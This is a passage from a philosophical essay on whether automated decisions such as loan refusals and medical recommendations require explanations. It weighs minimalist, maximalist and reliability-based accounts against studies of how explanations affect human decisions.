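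However, Rudin's claim that explanations "must be wrong" goes too far if it is applied to all explanations. "The model would have approved this applicant with a higher income" can be entirely true without reproducing the rest of the model. Rudin's argument applies to simple models meant to stand in for the original on every input, which a minimalist explanation of one refusal doesn't have to do.

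The lender might lose very little by adopting her proposal, since financial records already come as named inputs. In the pneumonia study, the readable model was slightly more accurate than the other methods tested. But Babic and colleagues point out that simple, understandable models are difficult to build for text and images. If the lender wanted to use applicants' letters, someone or something would first have to turn each letter into named inputs, and that step could be as opaque as the network it replaced.

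A readable model also doesn't supply the second condition's reasons by itself, as the asthma term showed.

### Explanation or understanding?

Páez doubts that "explanation" is the right word. He is responding to Erasmus and colleagues, who argue that four philosophical theories of scientific explanation apply to deep networks, since added complexity doesn't make something unexplainable. In one of these theories, Carl Hempel's, explaining an event means deducing it from general laws and particular facts, all of them true. Erasmus and colleagues treat a network's weights as the laws and the input as the particular facts.

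Páez replies that a list of weights is nothing like a law of nature, because it describes one custom-made artefact. He also argues that nobody could verify the list, because many different sets of weights can fit the same training data equally well. This second argument seems mistaken, because the lender has a file containing the weights it uses, even if the data don't determine which weights training will produce. His better point is that even a true list of weights would not show how the inputs relate to the output, because in a non-linear network each input's effect depends on the others.

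He would rather ask whether people understand a system, and judge this by what they can do with it. In an example he takes from the philosopher Henk de Regt, a student says that carbon dioxide causes global warming. She knows the cause, but she doesn't understand the warming until she can connect the two through something like the greenhouse effect. An applicant who hears only "because of your missed payment" is in a similar position. The second condition gives the applicant part of the connection.

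Understanding also includes being able to answer the what-if questions that Woodward expects an explanation to cover. The lender could show the applicant its letter and ask whether clearing her debt would have been enough. If a minimalist letter listed her low income, debt and missed payment, with a sensible reason for each, she might well say yes. She would be wrong, because the missed payment would still have counted against her.

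A lender using this standard would have to test its letters on people, and Páez accepts that there is no single benchmark for success. He also does not require explanations to be strictly true, and allows simplified models that are "true enough" for their purpose. The minimalist account is stricter on this point. Páez's looser requirement is risky for someone contesting a refusal, who needs to know what actually produced it.

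### Choices that a list of inputs leaves out

*Mathematical Decisions & Non-causal Elements of Explainable AI* (Kasirzadeh, 2019) gives the example of Nora, a competent job applicant whom an algorithm rejects. She might learn from a list of inputs that she has changed jobs too often, but not that the company defined a good employee as one who stays a long time because it found staff turnover expensive.

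Kasirzadeh divides Nora's question into five: which inputs caused the rejection, which correlated with it, what statistical assumptions and goals guided the training, what part the training data played, and which of Nora's qualities the company turned into numbers. Most explanation methods address only the first two. Kasirzadeh calls such explanations "minimalist", in a broader sense than Da Silva's, and argues for a "maximalist" approach that also covers the other three.

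The lender has made similar choices. Perhaps it trained its model to predict who would pay an instalment late, although it loses money mainly on people who never repay. A seasonal worker who always pays late but in full would then count as a bad borrower, but would be acceptable if the model predicted who never repays. Changing the inputs and rerunning the model would not reveal this choice. The lender could describe it once per model instead of once per applicant, so adding it would take fairly little work.

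### Reasons that people can contest

Describing a choice doesn't justify it. Maclure (2021), in *AI, Explainability and Public Reason*, argues that the law should require organisations that automate decisions to show they can explain and justify the ones that affect people's wellbeing, rights and opportunities. He relies on the philosopher John Rawls's idea of public reason. According to Rawls, people who exercise political power over others must be able to justify it with reasons that the others could accept, even if they have different religious or moral views. In outline, the argument is:

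1. When a decision affects people's vital interests, they need reasons that they can scrutinise.
2. An organisation can't give them such reasons if it can't explain what its system did.
3. The organisation should therefore not automate these decisions unless it can explain and justify the results.

A lender gives a training reason when it says, "The model counts your postcode because people there defaulted more often." Maclure also requires the lender to justify counting the postcode, so the minimalist account would satisfy him only if "plausible reasons" means justifying reasons. Da Silva replies that public reason requires at most a justification for permitting the tool.

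Someone might also doubt that a reason can publicly justify anything if it is only "most likely" the right one. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) answers a similar worry about opaque AI in science. He argues that explainable AI can provide public justificatory reasons, and that some uncertainty is inevitable even when people do all the work, because conclusions from evidence can always be wrong. The lender could likewise offer probable reasons, as long as it tells the applicant that they are only probable.

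Rawls's idea concerns political power, so Maclure's argument needs a further step before it applies to a private lender. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, offers one. Her argument covers any hierarchical institution, public or private, that people can't reasonably avoid, including those that control important goods such as credit. She argues that such institutions are fair and legitimate only if people can engage in "informed self-advocacy", which consists of three abilities:

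- **Representation.** People can have a say in what the rules are. For this they need a normative explanation, which states the rule and the main reasons in its favour.
- **Accountability.** People can get mistakes and unfair decisions corrected. This also takes a normative explanation.
- **Agency.** People can plan how to meet the rules. This takes a causal explanation, which states the rule and what people can generally do to satisfy it.

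Vredenburgh's causal explanations are about the world, such as what helps borrowers repay, rather than the causes of a single loan refusal. The minimalist account starts from the individual output.

Vredenburgh defends the need for reasons with the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013. Each application included a personality test, and all the employers rejected him. He learned from a friend that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Vredenburgh points out that most people in Behm's position don't have a lawyer for a father. If they learn only which feature counted against them, they may not see that it is objectionable, which supports having a second condition.

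Another of her examples shows that an explanation can meet both conditions and still be too weak. The Australian government used an algorithm to detect welfare debts by spreading people's yearly income evenly over the year. Suppose a seasonal worker earned A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13, when she claimed benefits. The algorithm would calculate her income as A$1,000 in every fortnight, and might send her a notice that she had claimed too much. A minimalist explanation could be that her yearly income most likely triggered the notice, because people who earn more are entitled to less. This would name the right element and give a plausible reason, but it would not show her that the calculation was wrong. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could challenge their notices without a detailed account of their own cases.

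The refused loan applicant could have several grounds for a complaint, and a minimalist explanation helps with some more than others:

- **Her record is false.** If she never missed a payment, naming the missed payment reveals the error. But correcting it won't get her the loan, because her high debt is still enough for a refusal. She needs the rule to find that out.
- **The lender misapplied its rule.** Perhaps its policy counts only payments more than 30 days late, and hers was three days late. "A missed payment" sounds accurate, so she needs the definition.
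- **The lender used an objectionable input.** If the model had counted her postcode, naming it would let her object, and the lender's reason would give her something specific to dispute.

Naming the elements with plausible reasons is therefore often enough to start a complaint, but not to work out whether it would succeed or change the outcome. For a model this simple, the lender could fix this by adding one sentence that states the rule.

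Vredenburgh acknowledges that, for complex systems, a simple explanation may be too inaccurate to use and an accurate one too complicated to follow, and that tailoring one to every person would cost too much. She proposes high-level descriptions of the rules, together with free experts who help people use them, as caseworkers do in some welfare systems. She would rule out opaque procedures when they distribute serious harms or important entitlements and people have no chance to learn how to comply. For other benefits, she would accept more abstract explanations.

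She also thinks existing tools make it easy to extract high-level rules from complex algorithms. That looks optimistic, given how often explanation methods disagree, and she herself says that false explanations can be useless or harmful. Some philosophers object to the right to explanation itself. *No right to an explanation* argues that in most cases people have no such right, and Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, argues that supporters of the right want something that may be impossible to extract from automated systems.

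### Do people meet a higher standard?

A loan officer who refuses an applicant might say, "I doubted that she could keep up with the repayments." Hardly anyone would ask for more detail about what went on in the officer's brain. Yet in 2018 a committee of the UK House of Lords called it unacceptable to deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless it could generate "a full and satisfactory explanation". Several researchers see a double standard and argue that if simplified reasons are good enough from people, they should be good enough from AI.

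Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, treats people, like deep networks, as systems whose reasoning nobody can follow step by step. People make sense of one another by adopting what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance, which means treating something as an agent that acts on beliefs and desires. This also works for a chess computer, whose next move is easier to predict by assuming it wants to win than by studying its circuits.

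Zerilli argues that an explanation with roughly this structure is often enough for judging whether an automated decision is justified, provided it also tracks the system's behaviour. That condition rules out explanations that merely sound sensible. His standard is close to the minimalist account, which also requires recognisable reasons tied to what produced the output. If he is right, the minimalist account requires about as much explanation as people normally give.

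According to *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust*, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton goes further and argues that AI systems don't need to explain themselves, because people can't explain their own neural processes. But the applicant wants to know what counted against her, which people can sometimes explain. She isn't asking the officer or the model to describe a neural process.

People are often wrong about what influenced their choices. In their 1977 review, *Telling More Than We Can Know*, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe an experiment in which 52 shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when the researchers suggested it.

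Petter Johansson and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. In some trials the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 13 per cent of the 354 swaps at the time. Including swaps they said afterwards they had suspected, the figure was no more than about 26 per cent. Some participants explained their choice by a feature that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

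These experiments resemble the tests in which researchers plant hints in questions to a language model, and many of the shoppers would have failed the minimalist account's first condition. But the shoppers were choosing stockings, while loan officers have the applicant's file and a written policy in front of them, so the results don't show that loan officers are equally unreliable.

Peters gives a different reply in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*. When people give reasons for a decision, they often then regulate themselves to think and act in line with those reasons. Suppose the loan officer tells an applicant that debt was the problem. Even if the officer was partly wrong about her own motives, she now has a reason to approve the applicant once the debt is gone, and to treat the next person's debt the same way. Her explanation becomes more accurate as she brings her decisions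 into line with it.

Software that calculates SHAP scores doesn't change the model it explains. A language model's stated reasons can affect what it writes next in the same text, but they don't affect its decision about the next applicant, because it reads that applicant's file in a separate run. Peters therefore warns that AI explanations may mislead people who expect a stated reason to carry this kind of commitment. The lender could make the commitment itself, for example by promising to approve the applicant if she fixes the listed problems within six months. It would then have a strong incentive to list the right problems.

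Maclure also rejects the comparison between minds and networks because it is limited to individual minds in isolation and leaves out the social and institutional side of human reasoning. A judge may not know all her own motives, but she has to publish her reasons, which a higher court can examine. A loan officer may have to follow a written policy and answer to a colleague who reviews her refusals. Such procedures can catch a bad decision even when nobody knows what really motivated it.

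Lenders can build procedures like these around an AI system too. Maclure accepts that interpretable algorithms aren't the only answer to opacity, and thinks social and institutional answers are often more trustworthy. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* adds that people can often explain a human decision from the social norms behind it, even when the decision-maker gives no reason. It also questions why an explanation someone gives us should be better than one we find for ourselves. An auditor can find such an explanation by changing one entry and rerunning the lender's model, but she can't repeat a loan officer's decision in the same way.

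## Should even this much be required?

An auditor can rerun the lender's model to find out why it refused an applicant, or she can check only how often the model is right. Several philosophers argue that the second kind of check can be enough, and that people may use a system that has proved reliable even if nobody can name the factors behind its outputs. Most of them are writing about medicine, where doctors have long relied on treatments they couldn't explain.

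### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Citrus fruit probably saved thousands of sailors from scurvy before anyone knew how it worked. Researchers still don't fully understand how paracetamol relieves pain, and doctors have long prescribed lithium without knowing its precise mechanism. The philosopher Alex London (2019) uses cases like these to argue that doctors often learn from experience what works before they learn why. *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues, 2022) quotes his view that medicine's knowledge of underlying causes is "in its infancy". London argues that if hospitals insisted on explanations anyway, they would have less accurate tools, and more patients would go undiagnosed or have unnecessary tests.

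London's historical examples count against demanding a mechanism, but he needs a further argument to show that we should require less than the minimalist account does. A doctor who prescribes lithium may not know how it works, but the minimalist account doesn't require her to. She can say that she prescribed it because the patient has bipolar disorder, and that lithium has helped other people with that condition. She has then identified the element that mattered and given a plausible reason for it. A doctor who prescribes lithium only because an opaque program recommended it may be unable to do either.

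Drugs and programs also differ in two ways. Pierce and colleagues cite Veliz and co-authors (2021), who point out that aspirin works the same way from year to year, while many algorithms change as they receive new data. A hospital could deal with this by freezing the program or testing it again after each change. The second difference, which is harder to remove, is that people decide how algorithms work but not how aspirin works, so it is fair to ask whether they could have built a clearer algorithm.

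Pierce and colleagues take the middle position that accuracy is usually enough to justify treating today's patient, as long as researchers keep looking for causes that would improve the care of future patients. But doctors also need to know what a program is accurately predicting. One review found 44 definitions of acute kidney injury among programs that predict it. Most programs nominally used the same international definition, but most versions of it left out urine output, the criterion that best predicts patients' outcomes. A program could therefore be 90 per cent accurate at predicting something other than the condition a doctor means to treat.

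### Reliability instead of reasons

Durán and Jongsma (2021) make a more general argument, which they call computational reliabilism. As Buijsman reports it, a doctor is justified in believing a program's result if the process that produced it gives trustworthy results most of the time. She could then accept a chemotherapy dose without knowing how the program calculated it.

A program is reliable in this sense only if it scores well in a test, people have designed, used and maintained it by sound methods, and its output is a good indicator for the decision at hand. Buijsman gives the example of a program that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces. Even if it did well in a test, it would not count as reliable, because experts know that facial structure is no guide to criminality.

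Experts can reject that program as soon as they hear what kind of input it takes. A program with 300 inputs is harder to judge. If most are sensible and a few are absurd, the experts need to know which ones influence the output, which is what the first condition requires. Durán and Jongsma don't want to abolish explanations either. Pierce and colleagues quote them as saying that giving up explanation altogether would defeat much of the purpose of medical AI, because people would no longer find it trustworthy.

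Krishnan (2020) asks what people want explanations for, and argues that they can get it in other ways. Buijsman describes three of these aims and her answers:

- **Justifying a decision.** A sufficiently reliable process already does this.
- **Preventing discrimination.** Comparing outcomes between groups can reveal bias, and developers have techniques for reducing it that don't require an explainable model.
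- **Reconciling the system's output with a person's own judgement.** It is enough to know which features the system considered.

Her second answer has some evidence for it, since Obermeyer and co-authors (2019), whom Da Silva cites, found biases in a system that was not explainable. Her third comes close to accepting the first condition. If "considered" means that the features influenced the output, not just that the system received them, people need exactly the list the minimalist account requires.

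### Institutions that can vouch for an opaque tool

Da Silva's own argument relies on the institutions that already decide which medical products people may use. He is replying to Maclure's case for a legal requirement. Da Silva describes the typical path of a medical AI tool in countries such as the UK, the US and Canada:

1. Funders and ethics boards set conditions for the research.
2. The developer tests the tool in clinical trials, and it must reach a performance target at each stage before it can go on to the next.
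3. If the tool counts as a medical device, a regulator reviews its safety and effectiveness.
4. Hospitals and public health systems decide whether to offer it, often after comparing its quality and cost with the alternatives.
5. Doctors decide whether to use it for a particular patient, under professional guidelines and the law of negligence.

Each step produces reasons for or against using the tool, and none of them requires anyone to say which inputs led to a recommendation. Da Silva argues that people already accept this process as good enough for drugs. When a public system has to ration care, he would apply a common standard for its decisions. They must be public, rest on reasons that the people affected can accept as relevant, and be open to appeal. He thinks an opaque tool can meet this standard.

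He doesn't claim that the process works well everywhere. Some tools escape regulators' scrutiny, and critics often complain that the standards of evidence are too low. For tools that keep learning, he wants stronger evidence before sale and regular independent audits afterwards. He also thinks doctors should tell patients when a tool is opaque, and should be liable if they use it on groups for which it hasn't been validated. Even then, he commits himself only to defending rigorously tested opaque AI for "at least" lower-risk uses.

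Trial results are a good answer to whether a hospital may use a tool, but a less complete answer to a patient who thinks the tool has got her case wrong. If the tool is right about 95 patients in 100, the trials justify using it, but she can't learn from them whether she is one of the other five. An appeal panel could review her case afresh and reach its own decision, with its own reasons. She would then have an explanation of the result, even though nobody had explained the tool.

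### A good tool with odd SHAP scores

Da Silva tests his view on an imaginary tool that has met high standards of safety and effectiveness in diverse populations and settings. It does as well or better on new data that differ in important ways from its training data. Its developers have agreed to extra audits if its performance leaves a set range, which it hasn't done for a long time. Patients whose doctors follow its recommendations do better in the long run than patients of the average doctor did before. Then someone runs a SHAP analysis, and the inputs that apparently contributed to its recommendations make no sense.

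Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, discuss an example in which a program recommends palliative care instead of chemotherapy for a patient called Hal, and turns out to have given a lot of weight to the fact that he likes badminton. The explanation doesn't show whether badminton stands in for something relevant to his prospects or reflects a bias in the training data.

Da Silva sees little reason to take his tool off the market. He would treat the odd result as a starting point for research, examine the underlying data more closely and audit the tool by other methods. Meanwhile, patients would keep benefiting from it, and doctors would tell them about the odd result. The tool would fail the second condition, because nobody could plausibly explain why those inputs should matter. It might also fail the first, since SHAP scores can be misleading.

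The pneumonia model also did well in accuracy tests, although following its predictions would have endangered patients with asthma. Da Silva, by contrast, stipulates that following his tool's advice makes patients healthier. Doctors could know this only from studies in which people acted on the advice. Without such studies, an odd explanation may be the only warning that the advice is harmful.

Even a large trial can miss harm to a small group. Suppose 2,000 patients receive care based on the tool, and the odd input affects the advice for one in 500, or four people. If the tool raises their risk of death from 10 to 30 per cent, the trial will have 0.8 extra deaths on average, which nobody would notice. Among a million patients, the same fault would cause 400. The hospital may still be right to keep using the tool if it saves many more people than that, but it should first look at the patients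 whose advice depends on the odd input. To find them, it needs an explanation that at least identifies that input.

### Justification in place of explanation

Babic and colleagues propose replacing explainability with justifiability. On one account they find promising, a system is justifiable if there is an acceptable ethical justification for how its use distributes expected benefits and harms. They conclude that people can trust a reliable and justifiable model even if they can't understand it. They think a right to a justification is what matters to people subject to automated decisions.

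One of their cases is a model that predicts when patients will die. Explaining how it made a prediction would not settle whether doctors should give a patient such disturbing information. In another, an algorithm ranks 100 patients for a kidney. The 50 white patients are in their fifties and in poor health, and the 50 Black patients are in their twenties and in good health, but the algorithm ranks all the white patients first. Nobody needs to know which inputs produced this ranking to see that it needs a defence.

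The duty to justify would vary with the decision. Babic and colleagues would not expect a justification for each prediction in high-frequency financial trading. They think justifications are particularly important for individual decisions about scarce resources such as medical care. For some cases in between, they suggest letting people apply for a justification. Humans would have to write the justifications, because Babic and colleagues doubt that software can or should settle conflicts between values.

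Another example from Babic and colleagues counts against their argument. In it, an otherwise fair and transparent algorithm for allocating organs reduces a patient's chances by a tenth if she drives a red sports car. They use this to show, correctly, that understanding an algorithm doesn't guarantee trust in it. But the patients have a good reason to lose trust, and they know it only because they can see the rule. If the model were opaque, an audit of outcomes would catch the fault only if someone thought to record the colour of patients' cars. Audits work well for race, which auditors know to check, but badly for faults that nobody expects.

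Taylor argues more directly against a right to explanation. She accepts that explanations can help people to check decisions for fairness and to plan their lives. But a right also requires that these benefits justify the burden of providing explanations, and she sees three obstacles:

- It is not clear that anyone can reliably find out which factors made a difference to the output of a complex system. Taylor treats this as an open question that researchers still dispute.
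- People often need to know the reasons behind a decision, and it may not even make sense to ask software for its reasons.
- Meeting the demand would force banks, hospitals and governments to become far more open than they have ever been about decisions by their own staff.

Taylor's mortgage example shows why she thinks people need reasons. An applicant who is refused a mortgage learns that her lack of a long loan history made a difference. A long history might show that someone uses credit responsibly, or it might only correlate with being rich. The applicant can't judge whether the refusal was fair until she knows which. Taylor therefore proposes judging automated systems by their outcomes, though she admits it is unclear how well this would protect people's autonomy.

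The obstacles she raises are smaller for the minimalist account than for the fuller explanations she has in mind. If a model has named inputs, a lender can change them, rerun the model and see which ones affect the result. The lender can also look in its own loan records for a real-world reason why those inputs matter, without treating the software as an agent. The first obstacle remains serious for images and long texts, where the list of possible elements has no natural end.

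Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, objects to individual explanations of government decisions, particularly counterfactual ones, for a different reason. If a child protection algorithm tells parents that they could keep their child by moving house or getting mental health treatment, the advice makes it easier for them to get what they want. But it also gives the state more power over their lives, since they can hardly refuse and have no way to question the connection between moving house and keeping the child. Pamuk wants governments to justify the whole system to the public, by standards that people have settled politically.

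Her argument shows that a list of changes is not enough for decisions like these. It is a weaker argument for giving the parents no explanation of their own case, because they would then be just as subject to the algorithm and know even less about it.

### What explanations do to the people who use them

If explanations made doctors and other users better at their work, that would be a good reason to require them, regardless of the philosophical arguments. The evidence is mixed. Da Silva cites a study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and co-authors (2021), which suggests that people understand simple models with few features better. But people using such a model didn't follow its recommendations more closely when that would have helped them, and they were worse at noticing and correcting its substantial mistakes. Jacobs and co-authors (2021), who studied a psychiatric case, suggest that giving health-care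 providers any explanation makes them more likely to follow inaccurate recommendations.

Reviews of medical studies don't settle whether explanations improve decisions. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, found 13 studies that measured how explanations affected performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect, and two found that people did worse than with AI that gave no explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* is more favourable. Of 34 studies that measured clinicians' decisions, 23 (68 per cent) reported better diagnoses and four found no change in accuracy.

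Some of those improvements may have little to do with explanations. In one of the imaging studies, accuracy rose from 78.8 to 80.9 per cent when similar examples were shown. In another, accuracy in neurosurgical diagnosis rose from 82.5 to 88.5 per cent when clinicians used an AI system with SmoothGrad heat maps. If those clinicians had no AI before, the system's diagnosis could account for the entire gain. Measuring the effect of explanations requires comparing the same AI with and without them. Counting studies also gives a small experiment as much weight as a large one.

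Explanations increased clinicians' trust or confidence in 24 of 33 assessments in the imaging review, which is good only if the AI is trustworthy. The scoping review mentions two studies with a more useful result, in which clinicians trusted the AI less after it "explained" incorrect advice. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* mentions work in which explanations were ineffective at revealing spurious correlations.

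These results are a strong argument against requiring every doctor to see an explanation with every recommendation. They don't count as strongly against the minimalist account, which requires only that someone be able to give an explanation. A hospital could choose not to show explanations to busy doctors but still use them for audits, complaints and research.

### Accurate systems and worse decisions

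Buijsman answers defenders of opaque AI on their own assumption that only outcomes matter. In high-risk settings, a person usually makes the final decision, so the outcome depends on what people do with the system's output as well as on its accuracy.

In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues (2023), participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, then saw the verdict of a program that was 86 per cent accurate and could change their answer. They earned more if they were right. In the control group, participants were right 55.5 per cent of the time without AI help and 53.9 per cent with it. When they disagreed with the program, they kept their own answer 72 per cent of the time.

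Buijsman blames this reluctance to switch, but it can't be the whole explanation. If participants switched in 28 per cent of disagreements, equally often whether the program was right or wrong, their accuracy should have risen by 0.28 × (86 − 55.5), or about 8.5 percentage points. Either they switched mostly when the program was wrong, or the program was less than 86 per cent accurate on the reviews they saw. Either way, its general accuracy was a poor guide to the result.

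People can also rely on a system too much. Dell'Acqua (2022) had 181 professional recruiters evaluate 44 job candidates with the help of AI. Recruiters with an 85 per cent accurate system did worse than those with a 75 per cent accurate one. Those with the better system spent less time on the task and made fewer clicks, apparently because they left more of the work to it. In another study, 758 consultants worked with or without GPT-4, a model from 2023. On business problems that GPT-4 handled badly, consultants who used it gave answers 23 per cent worse than those of consultants without AI, and a short training session in using it made their answers even worse.

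None of this shows that explanations would help. Buijsman acknowledges that in several studies, feature scores and counterfactuals improved people's performance little or not at all. He replies that participants in such studies were also no better at predicting what the system would do, so the methods had not given them any real understanding. He puts more weight on a few studies in which explanations made the AI's answers easier to check, and people relied on it less when it was wrong. In one, by Spatola (2024), participants solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave answers either with or without explanations. When the chatbot became less accurate, those who had seen only answers relied on it as much as before.

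This reply is also a problem for the minimalist account. If lists of influential features don't help people decide when to trust a system, meeting the first condition won't help them either. Buijsman's evidence supports explanations that people can use to check an answer, and these may need more than a list with plausible reasons.

He also argues that explanations help to correct mistakes over time. An applicant who agrees with every fact in her file but objects to what the lender concluded from them needs to know the lender's reasoning. But he accepts that if an opaque system still leads to better results despite these problems, its outcomes give no reason to reject it. He then relies on people's interest in controlling their own lives and challenging individual decisions.

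### The doctor's dilemma

Lim and colleagues turn from what patients need to what doctors need. Suppose a doctor favours one treatment and a highly accurate opaque program recommends another. If she keeps to her judgement, she knowingly chooses the option more likely to be wrong. If she defers to the program, she acts against her judgement without knowing what is wrong with it, and can't properly account for her decision.

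An explanation can help the doctor decide whether to follow the program's advice. In another of their examples, she finds that the program changed its recommendation partly because of the patient's ethnicity. She investigates and learns that people of that ethnicity are more likely to carry genes linked to a certain disease, which she had overlooked. She now has her own reason to change her mind, and she will remember it with future patients. If the link had been spurious, she could have rejected the advice.

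The first condition matters most here, because the program supplies the element and the doctor finds the reason in medical knowledge. The explanation still has to be accurate, and Lim and colleagues restrict their argument to models that people can understand directly and explanations that closely match the model. They cite research by Jabbour and co-authors in which explanations didn't improve outcomes because clinicians didn't understand their implications. They treat the benefit to doctors as one reason to prefer transparent AI, but a reason that a large enough gain in accuracy could outweigh.

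They also consider giving doctors plausible justifications that may not match how the program reached its output. They compare a language model that could write these to a skilled speaker whom a doctor hires to defend all her decisions, good or bad. The better the speaker, the less a patient can learn from his arguments about whether a decision was right. Savulescu co-wrote both this article and the proposal for justifiability, and the two are compatible because the later proposal leaves justification to people.

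### Explaining the final decision

Buijsman's solution is to change what the AI does. He concludes that people must be able to explain the final decision, but that they don't have to explain the AI's output if the decision doesn't depend on it too directly. He gives three examples:

- **Sepsis.** Instead of predicting whether a patient has sepsis, a system suggests hypotheses to consider and tests that would reduce the uncertainty. The doctor makes the diagnosis from the test results and can explain it without mentioning the AI.
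- **Breast cancer screening.** One radiologist and one AI system examine each scan independently, in place of two radiologists. If either flags a scan, the patient has further tests. In a Swedish study, this saved work and found more cancers.
- **Health insurance.** An AI system approves and pays the claims that score above a threshold. An employee evaluates the rest without AI help, and can explain any rejection.

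The lender could copy the insurance company. The lender's model would approve some applicants automatically, and a loan officer who couldn't see the model's output would decide the rest. The officer could then give a refused applicant the actual reasons, even if the model was opaque. The officer also wouldn't face the doctor's dilemma, because there would be no recommendation to disagree with.

But this arrangement can hide unfairness in which applications go to the officer. Suppose 500 people apply from each of two postcodes, and the officer would refuse 10 per cent of any group she reviewed. The model approves 80 per cent of applicants from the first postcode and 40 per cent from the second, for reasons unrelated to their finances. The officer reviews the other 100 from the first postcode and refuses 10, then reviews the other 300 from the second and refuses 30. Applicants from the second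 postcode are three times as likely to be refused, although she treats every file alike and can explain every decision.

The explanation tells an applicant why she was refused, but not why a neighbour with the same finances was approved. To explain the difference, someone would have to explain the model's output. The lender could find the overall pattern by comparing refusals across postcodes, as Krishnan recommends. Buijsman's arrangement therefore works best alongside such outcome checks, which he considers insufficient on their own.

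### Low-risk and high-risk uses

For low-risk uses, the evidence favours Da Silva. Explanations don't reliably improve people's decisions, they can make errors harder to spot, and a strict requirement could keep good tools away from patients. Testing is a better safeguard when mistakes do little harm and are soon noticed.

It is less clear which uses are low-risk. Da Silva gives the example of a tool that detects suicidal thoughts early. If its warnings only prompt a nurse to talk to people she would otherwise have missed, a false alarm leads to an unnecessary conversation. If a hospital uses the same tool to decide whom to send home, a patient could die because of a mistake. The risk depends on how people use the tool, so a regulator can't assess it from the software alone.

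High-risk uses don't all need the same treatment either. A trial can show whether patients do better when doctors follow an opaque tool, and strong evidence that they do could justify using it even when lives are at stake. Lending rarely produces such evidence. A lender finds out whether the people it lends to repay, but not whether the people it refuses would have. If its model refuses a group of reliable borrowers, its records will never show the mistake. The lender could learn more by lending to a random sample of the people its model would refuse, but that would be expensive and wouldn't help an applicant who wants to contest her refusal.

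| Use | Can results show whether it works? | Does the person affected need reasons? | Is a minimalist explanation needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending songs | Yes, quickly, because listeners skip bad choices | Rarely | No |
| Flagging scans for further tests | Largely, because the tests check each warning and missed cancers may appear later | Mainly for the diagnosis, which a doctor can explain | No, if trials support the whole procedure |
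| Deciding which pneumonia patients to send home | Only if a study follows patients whose doctors acted on the advice | Yes, and so does the doctor | Yes, unless such a study shows better outcomes and a doctor can explain each decision |
| Refusing loans | Not for the people refused | Yes, to correct errors and contest the refusal | Yes, unless a person decides independently and can explain the refusal |
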